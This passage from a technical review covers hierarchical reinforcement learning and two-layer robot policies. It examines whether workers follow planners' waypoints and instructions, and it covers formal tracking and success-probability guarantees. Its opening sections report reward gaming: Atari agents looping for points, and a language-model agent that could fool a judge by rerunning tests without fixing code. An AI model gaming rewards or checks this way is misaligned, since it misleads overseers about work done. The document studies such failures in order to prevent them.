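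Sharma and colleagues also check the planning manager's subgoals by simulating the worker and testing whether its final state is similar enough to the subgoal. This should remove subgoals the worker can't approach. But a worker that scores well on the similarity measure without serving the subgoal's purpose would still pass, because the check uses the same measure.

Some recent systems exploit the score of the whole task rather than a subgoal. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that got stuck in reward loops in Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a joey at the top of the screen, but agents stayed in a corner and punched enemies for points. In the paper's hierarchical system, the workers train on subtasks such as "climb up" beforehand and then stay fixed, so the loops aren't evidence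 of workers learning to game their subgoals.

Language-model agents can have similar problems with rewards for intermediate steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a reward for repeatedly fixing and retesting a program. An agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything, so the system adds automatic penalties for repeated and empty commands. It has no manager and worker, but its step rewards play much the same role as subgoal rewards.

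Researchers have observed search programs failing because they minimized a misleading distance, a manager exploiting a novelty bonus, and agents exploiting a game score. We can reasonably infer that trained workers exploit subgoal rewards in similar ways, but only the robot arm case shows this directly. A stronger test would record the worker's subgoal reward alongside an independent measure of the intended result, and check that another behaviour could have achieved that result in time.

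### Can the manager learn to avoid subgoals that the worker games?

As the first section explained, a manager should learn to avoid a gamed subgoal that brings little task reward. This is the main reason to think gaming may not matter much in practice.

It works in Example 2. Suppose that the manager chooses a subgoal every eight steps and earns its reward when the worker reaches (3, 0). It would learn that setting (3, 0) at the start leaves the worker at the wall. If it set (3, 2) instead, the worker could go round the end of the wall, getting closer to the subgoal at every step, and arrive in five steps. At its next decision, at step 8, the manager could set (3, 0), now two steps away. The worker would arrive at step 10, three steps later than by the best route.

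In a July 2022 blog post, also called *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner and colleagues write that training all the parts together teaches Director's manager to select achievable goals. They found that it often chose the most distant goals the worker could reach. Managers don't always learn to choose reachable goals, since HIRO's could succeed with subgoals far beyond their workers' reach.

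The worker responds to a subgoal the same way even after the manager learns to avoid it. If a person replaced the manager in Example 2 and set the subgoal (3, 0), the worker would still wait at the wall.

Rare accidents are harder for the manager to learn from. Suppose a gamed subgoal gains one extra point each time it is used, but once in 1,000 uses it causes an accident that loses 2,000 points. On average, the subgoal loses one point per use. Until the accident happens, though, all the manager's experience favours the subgoal, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it will not happen in the first 100 uses and a 37 per cent chance that it will not happen in the first 1,000.

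The manager also can't learn to avoid harm that the task reward leaves out. A robot might damage its legs while taking a shortcut to its subgoal. If the task reward measures only whether the robot reaches an object, the shortcut counts as a success, and more training would only reinforce the manager's reliance on it.

A manager can also miss an outcome that the task reward does cover, because the agent has never tried it. Ye and colleagues tested a neural manager trained on the game score in Kangaroo. It averaged 10,601 points but never reached the third floor, although climbing earned far more points in the long run. A non-hierarchical agent that first learned from games directed by hand-written rules reached the fourth floor in every test and averaged 114,665 points. Training on real outcomes had left the neural manager in a loop of collecting points in the corner, because those points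 came much sooner than the points from climbing.

The manager also takes time to adjust when the worker changes. The worker might carry out a subgoal properly for most of its training and then learn a shortcut. The manager would keep setting that subgoal until it had trained on enough bad results. Director shortens this delay by using the current worker in its imagined sequences, but the manager can't learn from a bad result that the world model fails to predict.

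Relabelling can remove the evidence altogether. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) records the state the worker reached as the manager's subgoal, as Hierarchical Actor-Critic does. In Example 2, the manager would set (3, 0) and the worker would wait at (2, 0), but the record would show that the manager set (2, 0) and the worker reached it. Hierarchical Actor-Critic's subgoal tests would preserve some of the evidence.

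## Robot policies with a slow planner and a fast controller: does the controller use the plan?

Many recent robot policies also run at two speeds. The manager is a vision-language model, a large neural network trained on images and text, that runs at roughly 7 to 10 Hz (times per second). The worker is a much smaller network that outputs motor commands at 120 to 200 Hz. Robotics papers usually call these two layers the planner and the controller. The manager's subgoal can be a short text such as "reach for the carrot", a series of waypoints for the arm, an image with a path drawn on it, or a latent vector, a list of internal numbers that a person can't read directly.

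Most of these systems learn by imitation. People steer a robot through each task many times, and the networks learn to reproduce the recorded actions. The worker receives no subgoal reward to exploit, but it can learn a shortcut from the data. It usually receives camera images as well as the subgoal, and if the images alone are enough to predict the recorded action, it can imitate the recordings perfectly without using the subgoal. It could then reach every subgoal without being controlled by the planner.

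### A plan made of waypoints

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, built a two-layer system to test whether the worker uses the plan. They adapted π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In their version, the manager writes a plan of up to seven waypoints, each giving a target pose for the arm, an open or closed gripper, and the number of steps to get there. The worker starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a sequence of actions. It carries out as many of these as the waypoint specifies, up to 32, then takes the next waypoint.

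The training plans came from the demonstrations. An algorithm picked a few moments from each recording so that straight lines between the robot's positions at those moments stayed close to its real movement. It also marked every moment when the gripper opened or closed.

At first the manager was too slow to be useful on a real robot because it generated its plan one value at a time. In simulation, a full plan of seven waypoints with eight values each took 56 passes through the large network, plus one to process the images and instruction. On a two-armed robot, whose waypoints contain more values, a plan took 1,094 milliseconds to generate and the planned movement lasted only about half a second, so the arms moved 29 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues then had the network output a whole waypoint in each pass. This cut the planning time to 125 milliseconds, and the arms moved 66 per cent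 of the time.

### Erasing the destinations

A faster plan is of little use if the worker disregards it. Xie and colleagues measured this in two ways. The first measure, sensitivity, compares the effect of the waypoint with the worker's ordinary variation from one run to the next:

sensitivity = change in actions after altering the waypoint ÷ change in actions after drawing new random noise

Both changes are medians over 64 stretches of movement. The images and the instruction stay the same, and so does the noise when the waypoint changes. This directly measures goal dependence. The second measure, utility, is the success rate with the real plan minus the success rate with an altered plan.

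To erase a destination, they replaced the target pose with the arm's pose at the start of the stretch, so a worker that followed the plan would stay where it was. Erasing the destination changed the actions only 0.6 per cent as much as drawing new noise did. Other inputs had larger effects. Relative to new noise, adding four steps to the waypoint's duration changed the actions 19 per cent as much, a different instruction 158 per cent and a different image from the main camera 281 per cent.

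Xie and colleagues then erased every destination while the robot carried out whole tasks. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, divided into four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. With the real plans, the system succeeded in 91.0 per cent of 500 runs on LIBERO-Long, the group with the longest tasks. Erasing the destinations did not lower this rate.

The manager and the worker had learned from the same demonstrations, so the planned waypoints could lie close to the arm's actual path even though they had almost no influence on it. Watching the robot would therefore not have revealed the problem.

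### When the worker relied on the plan too much

The worker originally received the waypoint as a few extra inputs. As a first repair, Xie and colleagues also fed the destination into every layer of the worker's network, as a displacement from the current pose. Like the bias-free projection in FeUdal Networks, this was meant to build goal dependence into the network's structure. The middle column shows that it made the worker depend far too much on the goal.

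| | Original worker | Unrestricted repair | Restricted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the destination | 0.6% | 348% | 42.6% |
| Response to a changed camera image, compared with the original | 100% | 27% | 82% |
| Success with the real plan | 91.0% | 15% | 96.2% |
| Success lost by erasing destinations | 0 points | 14 points | 7.4 points |

With the unrestricted repair, the worker learned a different shortcut. In a demonstration, the displacement to the next waypoint is roughly the sum of the actions leading to it. If the hand moves ten centimetres to the right in five equal steps, a network can get every action right by dividing ten by five, without using the images. But during execution, a robot needs the images to correct small errors. The repaired worker used them too little, and all its failures were timeouts.

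High sensitivity therefore can't be the aim in itself, since the worst of the three systems was the most sensitive. Utility doesn't reveal the fault either. The unrestricted system lost 14 of its 15 percentage points when the destinations were removed, so it depended almost completely on the plan and still could not do the tasks. Sensitivity and utility both need to be read together with the success rate and the worker's response to its other inputs.

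The second repair, called normalized goal modulation, kept the extra route but restricted it in three ways:

- The route supplies the destination only in the early stages of refining the noise, which settle the rough movement. The later stages rely more on the images.
- During training, the program adds random errors to the destination but leaves the recorded actions unchanged, so the worker can't calculate the actions from the destination alone.
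- In 15 per cent of training examples, a blank replaces the destination, so the worker also learns to manage without one.

Success on LIBERO-Long rose to 96.2 per cent, and the average over all four groups rose from 95.85 to 98.45. Erasing the destinations now lowered success on LIBERO-Long by 7.4 points, to 88.8 per cent, so the worker did use them, but the images and the instruction alone were enough for most tasks.

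Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of these gains. The unrestricted version also used the older, slower manager, so its comparison with the other two is less exact. On the real robot, the restricted repair raised successes from 46 to 51 out of 60, a difference too small to be strong evidence. Erasing a destination tests only whether the worker needs it. A stricter test would move the waypoint to another sensible place and check whether the arm goes there.

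### Asking for a different object

A similar test for written instructions is to ask for something else in the same scene. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to four policies. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 combine a vision-language model with an action network, while FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict future video. Each LIBERO-Object scene contains six objects, and the usual instruction tells the robot to pick up a particular one. The researchers instead named another object that the robot could see and reach.

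The table shows how often the arm made a committed approach to each object.

| Policy | Newly requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

All four policies complete at least 98 per cent of the tasks in LIBERO-Object when given the usual instructions. Those scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether the policies would follow a different instruction.

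Jiang and colleagues next checked whether the new request had been lost inside the network. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the requested object from the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and it was right almost every time. But the probe used the states for the instruction's words, where the object's name would most be expected. Its success shows that the network hadn't erased the name, but not that the name reached the part that produces actions.

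Other measurements suggest where the instruction's influence weakens. By an attention-based measure, the instruction accounted for about 26 to 28 per cent of the information that π0.5's action network drew from its inputs in the LIBERO tasks, and about 10 per cent on the real robot. Before training on the robot tasks, π0.5's internal states for the same object clustered together, but afterwards many of them clustered by scene. Jiang and colleagues point out that neither finding proves what caused the failures.

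### Where the image does not give the task away

These policies do not ignore language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success fell in every group of LIBERO tasks, and in LIBERO-Goal it fell from at least 97 per cent to between 4 and 12 per cent.

LIBERO-Goal differs from the other groups because its ten tasks share one scene. The same bowl, stove and drawer could appear with the instruction "put the bowl in the drawer" or "put the bowl on the stove", so the policy can't tell from the image which task to do.

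*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same division by training a policy without any instructions. The table shows these results beside the range for Jiang's four policies when given random sentences.

| LIBERO tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only | Four policies given random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 37–75% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 49–87% |
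| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 48–80% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 4–12% |

In LIBERO-Goal, the image-only policy succeeded almost exactly 10 per cent of the time, the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random and performing it perfectly. In the other groups, it did about as well as the full policy or slightly worse. In RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, the image-only policy averaged 44.6 per cent over 24 tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the policy with instructions.

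Lian and colleagues' result shows that a policy can score well on these benchmarks without instructions, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. The last column suggests that such policies do use them. In LIBERO-Object the image is enough, yet random sentences still lower the four policies' scores by between 13 and 50 percentage points. One possible reason is that an unfamiliar sentence disturbs a network trained only on the usual ones. A policy can therefore depend on its instruction without using the instruction's meaning.

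### Words that call up a learned movement

To study what policies do when they get a task wrong, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, altered instructions or scenes in 381 tests of π0.5 and compared each run with the behaviour in the demonstrations. The robot repeated the original task in 52 per cent of runs. In another 15 per cent, it carried out a different task that it had learned in training but that the altered instruction had not asked for. It followed the changed requirement, or nearly did, in 27 per cent.

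In those 15 per cent of runs, changing the words clearly changed the behaviour. The instruction selected the wrong one of the movements the policy had learned, but the cameras still guided how the arm carried it out. When the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them by ten centimetres, the arm adjusted accurately for the shift but went to the object in the usual place, not the one the instruction named.

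The researchers also changed the internal message between the two layers, which makes this the closest test of a latent subgoal. The action network in π0.5 reads internal states computed by the vision-language model, and they replaced these with states computed from another task's opening image and instruction. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, which never happened with the original states. With GR00T N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200 runs. The worker clearly depends on this message, but neither policy completed the other task in any run. Because the new states came from both the image and the instruction, the test does not isolate the effect of the instruction.

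Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that different policies take different shortcuts. They asked for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three of the six policies closed it where the scene's original task required. The other three, including π0.5, usually closed it where the requested object had stood during training.

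This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly went for the original object, but the two results could be compatible. If the original object now stands where the requested object stood in training, both shortcuts lead to the original object. Only a scene in which those two positions differ can distinguish the shortcuts.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. The word "red" was paired with a downward movement in training, but the red object was at the top in the test. GR00T N1.6 picked the correct object in 5 per cent of runs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two objects. The word had a strong and consistent effect, but the policy had learned to associate it with a movement instead of a colour.

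The same work trained policies to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When asked for fries and then a drink, the policies tended to reach for the burger first, because every demonstration had begun that way. One of a manager's main purposes is to rearrange familiar steps. A manager could set the fries alone as the subgoal, but this would help only if that subgoal influenced the worker more than the sight of a full tray did.

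### Instructions about how to act

A manager often needs to tell the worker how to move as well as which object to move to, for example to approach from the left or grasp a carrot by its green end. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on five publicly available policies in SIMPLER, a simulator for robot-arm tasks.

In the test that most resembles a working hierarchy, a vision-language model watched the robot and regularly added a description of the next small step to the task instruction. Success rates fell for all five policies, by 12 to 17 percentage points. When the model intervened only after detecting a failure, the change ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 4.

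Bad advice from the manager could explain part of this fall, so a second test controlled the advice more carefully. The researchers collected failed runs, had a stronger model write a correction for each, and restarted the runs from the same position. They also tried reversed corrections, such as "right" in place of "left". Across the three general-purpose policies combined, 12.8 per cent of the failed runs succeeded with the real corrections and 11.8 per cent with the reversed ones. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the five policies.

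Simply trying again rescued 28.2 per cent, but this comparison is less fair because the retries drew new random noise, while the corrected runs kept the noise that had led to the failure. The reversed corrections are a better control because they differ from the real ones only in content. Of 50 corrections checked by hand, 44 matched what had gone wrong, so poor advice can't easily explain the result.

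### What carries over to a manager's subgoals

Most of these experiments changed a user's instruction, not a manager's subgoal, so their percentages don't apply directly to two-layer systems. A manager's subgoals change during a task, while a user's instruction usually doesn't, so a worker trained on subgoals has at least seen them change. A waypoint is also more precise than a sentence. Only Xie and colleagues changed a manager's waypoints and nothing else, and they studied a single system.

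The explanation for the failures does carry over. Lian and colleagues express it with an inequality. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the recorded action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the mutual information between instruction and action given the image, the same kind of measure that Zhou and colleagues used for goals. The right side is the instruction's entropy given the image, or how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known. The instruction can't add more information about the action than this remaining uncertainty.

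If one task accounts for 95 per cent of the recordings of a scene and another for 5 per cent, the entropy of the task given the scene is about 0.29 bits. If every recording of the scene shows the same task, the entropy is zero, and a network can reproduce the recordings equally well with or without the instruction. Many robot datasets are close to this second case, because it is convenient to set up a scene once and record the same task repeatedly.

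The same inequality holds for a subgoal g, if the worker also sees the image and the instruction:

I(g; a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(g | v, ℓ)

This condition is harder for a manager to meet than for a user, who can want something that nobody could guess from the scene. A manager adds no information if it computes its subgoal deterministically from the same image and instruction that the worker receives. The subgoal may still save the worker some computation, but the worker can learn from the recordings without using it.

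When the instruction adds no information, the recordings are equally consistent with a network that uses it and one that doesn't, so other features of the training determine which is learned. In LIBERO-Object, random sentences affected the policies even though the scene gives the task away. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that zero information prevents the network from learning to depend on the instruction.

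The inequality also doesn't fully explain the waypoint experiment. Those waypoints came from the recorded movements, so they contained useful information about the actions. The unrestricted repair relied on that information too heavily, but the original worker had the same information and hardly used it, so how a subgoal enters the network evidently matters too.

### Recordings that make the shortcut fail

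The most direct remedy is to collect recordings in which the shortcut gives the wrong action. Lian and colleagues recommend scenes that allow several tasks, as in LIBERO-Goal, so that a policy must use the instruction to choose among them.

Chen, Hou and colleagues address the opposite shortcut, in which the policy responds to an instruction with a fixed movement, wherever the objects are. They pair recordings that share an instruction but require different actions because the objects are in different places. In simulation, they made the second recording by mirroring the scene and the movement, and kept it only if the mirrored movement worked. π0.5's success rate rose from 36 to 59 per cent when two objects swapped places, but only from 21 to 28 per cent when the instructions were altered. The smaller gain is consistent with the method, because the added recordings varied the objects' positions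 but not the instructions.

In a real-robot experiment, each policy learned from 400 demonstrations. A policy trained on a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. Spreading the demonstrations over four layouts raised this to 30, and also processing the matching recordings together during training raised it to 35. Since the number of demonstrations stayed the same, the gain came from which ones were used and how the policy was trained on them.

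The images have to show which action is right. In one early version, the researchers mirrored the scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the picture. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent, because the policy now had two different actions for scenes that looked nearly alike.

### Changing the training or the use of existing policies

New demonstrations are expensive to collect, so other remedies use existing data. LangForce trains a policy so that the instruction is easier to guess from its planned action than from the image alone. This resembles DIAYN's reward for options that a classifier can recognize. Only 64 learned vectors pass from the vision-language model to the action network. One training branch computes them from the image alone, and the other also uses the instruction. An extra training term favours vectors that help to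 predict the instruction.

This raised average success from 47.8 to 52.6 per cent in RoboCasa and from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that look different from the training data. The new connection between the layers accounts for 2.3 of the 11.3 points gained in SimplerEnv. In a real-world test with four vegetables recorded in the same scene, Lian and colleagues report 97 successes in 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy.

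However, LangForce's better grasp of the task did not make it respond better to advice. When Park and colleagues tested it along with four other policies, adding small-step instructions lowered its success rate from 73.6 to 56.9 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues correct π0.5 while it runs, without retraining it. They distinguish two routes from the instruction to the action. In one, the words help pick out the object in the image and the action network reads the result, while in the other, the action network reads the words directly. With neither route blocked, the arm reached a moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero and blocking the direct route raised it to 64, so the two routes were directing the arm towards different places.

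Their method strengthens the first route's effect on the action and removes the second's. When objects had changed places, it raised the success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. The direct route has little effect in familiar scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs without it. But the method needs a network that can already find the named object in the image. π0, an older related model, never reached for moved objects when either route was blocked.

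### Workers trained on many kinds of command

A manager can steer a worker only with commands that the worker has learned to tell apart. In most robot recordings, one sentence describes the whole task, so during training the worker receives the same words while the arm approaches, grasps and lifts.

Park and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a description of the current movement to each part of 43,771 recordings. The policies then moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for policies that had the same amount of training on the original sentences and 50 per cent expected by chance. Regular small-step instructions still reduced success, but by 2.0 points on average instead of 13.1.

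This responsiveness also did not extend far beyond the kinds of instruction in the training data. In one test, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the policy could tell which side was open only from the instruction. In all successful runs, regardless of policy, the arm passed over the barrier. When the instruction named an end of the carrot to grasp or a part of a towel to place a spoon on, the retrained policies complied no more often than expected by chance.

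In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had more success with a wider range of commands. They used other AI models to label recordings of a real robot arm with nearly two million commands. Some name a task or a smaller step, such as "reach for the carrot". Others name a simple motion, such as "move left", or give points in the camera image for the gripper to grasp at or move through. At each moment in training, the worker receives one command chosen at random.

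A person first took the manager's place and could change the command at most once every two seconds. The person completed nearly all the tasks when every kind of command was available. When limited to whole-task commands, the same worker did worse than with any other single kind. Since the worker and the tasks stayed the same, this is good evidence that the commands change the worker's behaviour in ways that help with the task.

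They then trained a vision-language model as the manager, which chose a new command every five steps. The table shows average success across familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

| Underlying policy | Standard version, no manager | Steerable worker with a manager |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50.5% | 84.6% |
| π0.5 | 61.3% | 83.7% |

These gains combine the effects of a better-trained worker and an added manager. A further experiment, by Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of the commands. They used Gemini 3.0, a general-purpose model, as the manager for tasks with several steps. The robot completed 84 per cent of the steps on average when the manager could choose among different kinds of command, and 64 per cent when it could name only smaller tasks.

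One failed run shows why the choice of command matters. The manager issued the command "grasp the screw", and the robot picked up a piece of corn. The manager detected the mistake and commanded the robot to release the corn, but then could only repeat "grasp the screw". The robot took the corn again, and later a mushroom. With a wider choice of commands, the manager could have sent the gripper towards the screw with "move up and left".

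The two studies also differ in what the worker receives, which may matter. Park and colleagues added their descriptions to the task instruction, so the worker always had the overall task and could fall back on its usual way of doing it. A steerable worker receives only the current command, such as "move left", so it has no task instruction to follow instead. This resembles the information hiding in Dayan and Hinton's maze, where workers did not receive the task given to their manager. No one has yet tested how much of the improvement comes from withholding the task instruction.

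The worker's training still affects how it follows commands. When told to "move left" with an empty gripper, it usually moves left and down towards something it could pick up. This often helps, but if there are two objects on that side, it may choose the wrong one. The method also needs recordings with varied behaviour. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues say it would not suit LIBERO, where the demonstrations of each task are nearly identical, because new labels can't teach a worker movements that its recordings don't contain.

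## Two-rate controllers with a proved tracking bound

Xie and colleagues needed experiments to discover that their robot's worker barely used the planned waypoints. For some simpler machines, engineers can prove in advance that a fast controller will stay close to a slow planner's path. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* gives such a proof.

### Two models of one robot

The planner acts as the manager and uses a simple model of the machine, while the tracking controller acts as the worker and uses a detailed one. In the main example, a robot crosses a flat maze. In the planner's model, the robot's acceleration can be set directly to anything between −1 and 1 along each axis. The real robot can change its acceleration only gradually, so the controller sets the rate of change, between −2 and 2.

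Both models are linear, which means that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input. Let x̄ and ū be the state and input of the simple model, and x the state of the detailed one. At every fast step, the controller's command is

u = Rū + Qx̄ + K(x − Px̄)

The matrix P maps the planner's state to the matching state of the detailed model. The first two terms reproduce the planned movement, and the third pushes the robot back toward the matching state whenever it deviates.

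### Why the error stays small

The proof measures the mismatch between x and Px̄ with V, a weighted squared difference. The weights ensure that V is at least the squared distance between the robot's position and the planned one. For example, if V stays below 0.04 square metres, the robot stays within 0.2 metres of the planned position.

At each fast step, the controller reduces the mismatch while the planner's input may add to it. The combined effect satisfies

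new V ≤ (1 − w) × old V + w × γ²‖ū‖²

Here w is a number between 0 and 1, ‖ū‖ is the size of the planner's input, and γ depends on the two models and the controller. The right side is a weighted average, so the new V can't exceed the larger of the old V and γ²‖ū‖². The distance from the plan therefore never exceeds

ε = the larger of √V at the start and γ × the largest planner input allowed

This ε is the guaranteed precision. If the robot starts with no mismatch, halving the planner's acceleration limit also halves ε.

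The bound also guarantees a form of goal dependence. Suppose ε is 0.2 metres, and two plans from the same start are more than 0.4 metres apart at some moment. The robot can't be within 0.2 metres of both, so it must behave differently under the two plans. The bound doesn't guarantee this for plans that are never more than 0.4 metres apart.

### A corridor with a safety margin

Suppose the robot's centre must stay within 1.0 metre of the middle of a corridor, and the tracking error is at most 0.2 metres. The planner must then use only positions within 0.8 metres of the middle. A planned position of +0.8 puts the robot between +0.6 and +1.0, which is still allowed. Engineers call this tightening the planner's constraints. The planner's inputs need a similar margin, because the controller needs some motor capacity left for corrections.

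The main theorem assumes that both models are linear and exact, with no outside disturbances. The controller must be able to stabilize the detailed model, and the detailed model must be able to reproduce the simple model's motion when the planner's input is zero. Both models must start at the same position, inside the tightened limits. For any planner that respects those limits, the theorem then guarantees the following:

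- **Tracking:** the robot stays within ε of the plan at every fast step.
- **Output constraints:** the robot is inside the permitted area at every slow step, when the planner makes a decision.
- **Input constraints:** the controller's commands stay within their limits at every fast step if Q is zero, as it is in the maze. Otherwise, this guarantee also covers only the slow steps.

The second guarantee does not ensure that the robot stays in the corridor between slow steps. A plan could be at +0.8 metres at two successive slow steps but move to +0.9 between them. The robot could then reach +1.1, outside the corridor, while staying within 0.2 metres of the plan. Limiting how fast the planned state can change might prevent this, but *Layered Multirate Control* leaves that for future work.

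In the maze, the planner made one decision per second, and the narrowest corridor was 0.75 units wide. With a controller that acted at least twice per second, ε was at most 0.23, which left the planner a strip at least 0.29 units wide. With a controller that acted once per second, ε was 0.83, which left no room for any plan. However, faster control came with a lower limit on the planner's acceleration. On a different route, the robot entered the forbidden area when the constraints were not tightened. With tightened constraints, it stayed out, although it briefly crossed the planner's stricter boundary when turning.

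### Layers as copies of one problem

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, by Matni, Ames and Doyle, explains more generally why layers need such bounds. It starts with one large problem, such as making a robot visit two places in order without exceeding its physical limits, and gives each layer its own copy of the robot's trajectory. Requiring the copies to match exactly would leave the problem as hard as before, so the paper lets them differ. Each layer can then solve its own part at its own speed, but the layers have to keep the differences small.

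In aircraft control, for example, the guidance layer sends a desired trajectory down to the control layer, which sends the tracking error back up. The bound in *Layered Multirate Control* limits the difference between these two layers. It doesn't cover errors from higher layers, such as those that arise when a decision layer represents a continuous space as a coarse grid. Matni and colleagues also assume a perfect model, and say that how to treat uncertainty systematically in layered systems is an open problem.

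### Combining the success rates of learned workers

The tracking theorem holds for any planner that respects the limits, so a learned manager that respects them could direct a proven controller and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee is harder to extend to a learned worker, because a neural network replaces the formula the proof depends on. For learned workers, researchers usually try to prove only that the worker will probably reach a goal region without entering a forbidden one. HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic train workers to reach subgoals but don't provide even this weaker guarantee.

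*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine workers' success rates. Each worker has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. Any worker that could come next must be able to start wherever the previous one finishes. If each worker reaches an exit state within its time limit with at least a certain probability from every entry state, the manager can plan with a small model. In this model, each worker succeeds with that probability, and otherwise the whole task fails. Neary and colleagues proved that the real system's chance of success is at least as high as the small model's.

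The agent had to succeed 95 per cent of the time in a labyrinth with 1,600 states. The manager first planned a short route past lava, which required one worker to succeed 97 per cent of the time. That worker reached only 88 per cent within its training budget, so the manager switched to a longer route that used five other workers. Each needed a success rate of about 99 per cent, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951. The method also worked when the agent saw only images of its surroundings, and in a physics simulation of a rolling ball, whose state is four numbers.

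But the 95 per cent figure is not proved, because it relies on estimates of the workers' success rates. In the 1,600-state labyrinth, Neary and colleagues ran each worker 300 times from random entry states. Even 300 successes in 300 runs would give 95 per cent confidence only that the average success rate is at least about 99 per cent. The theorem concerns the success rate from the worst entry state, which could be much lower than the average.

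### Replacing test runs with a certificate

A certificate is a mathematical function whose existence proves that a policy meets its requirement. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, describe one that works like a risk score. To prove a success probability of at least ρ, the score must meet three conditions:

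- It is at most 1 in every starting state.
- It is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the goal or the score reaches that threshold, each step lowers the score on average by at least some fixed amount.

For a probability of 95 per cent, the threshold is 20. A positive score that starts at 1 or below and falls on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The score can't keep falling forever, so if it never reaches 20, the system must reach the goal.

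One program trains a neural network to produce the score, and another checks the conditions. The checker divides the space of states into small cells and tests a slightly stricter condition in each to allow for variation within the cell. If a condition fails, it returns the failure as a counterexample for further training. Checking takes much more computation as the state grows. With 100 divisions per number, a state of two numbers needs 10,000 cells, and a state of six needs a trillion.

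High probabilities are also hard to prove, because the score has to rise steeply between starting states and unsafe ones. For a probability of 99.9999 per cent, the threshold is a million. Badings and colleagues train the network on the logarithm of the score, which reduces the threshold to about 13.8. They proved probabilities that high for individual neural policies, but did not combine several policies to perform a longer task.

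### Three certified legs across nine rooms

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) did combine certified workers in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. Their agent crosses a square of nine rooms while random noise disturbs every step, and its state is just its two position coordinates. They first trained a single policy for the whole trip, but it sometimes hit walls, and they could not prove any success probability for it.

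They then divided the trip into legs between rooms, and trained a worker and a certificate for each. They proved success probabilities of 57.7 to 75.1 per cent for nine legs. The best complete route used three of them, with probabilities of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent. Multiplying these gives a guarantee of about 33 per cent for the whole trip.

This is a lower limit, and the true success rate may be much higher. In the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted, the agent never entered an unsafe area. But the success rates of successive legs multiply, as they did for SCOPE's subgoals, so long plans are hard to certify. Guaranteeing a 95 per cent success rate over ten legs would require guaranteeing about 99.5 per cent on each leg.

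### When a guarantee excludes nothing

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tried a larger problem, with rooms of 20 by 20 cells and moving enemies. They trained four workers, one for each exit direction, and learned a simplified model of the rooms. A planning program then used the model to compute the manager's choices.

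Their guarantee bounds the average difference between a worker's real value and its value in the simplified model, with 95 per cent confidence. With a discount of 0.99, the bound is about 99 times the model's prediction error. The measured errors were between 0.48 and 0.78, so the bounds were between about 48 and 77. All the values lie between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1, and the guarantee adds no information.

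The table compares the model's predictions with test runs. The last two columns are discounted.

| Rooms | Lives | Enemies | Success rate | Predicted value | Value in test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

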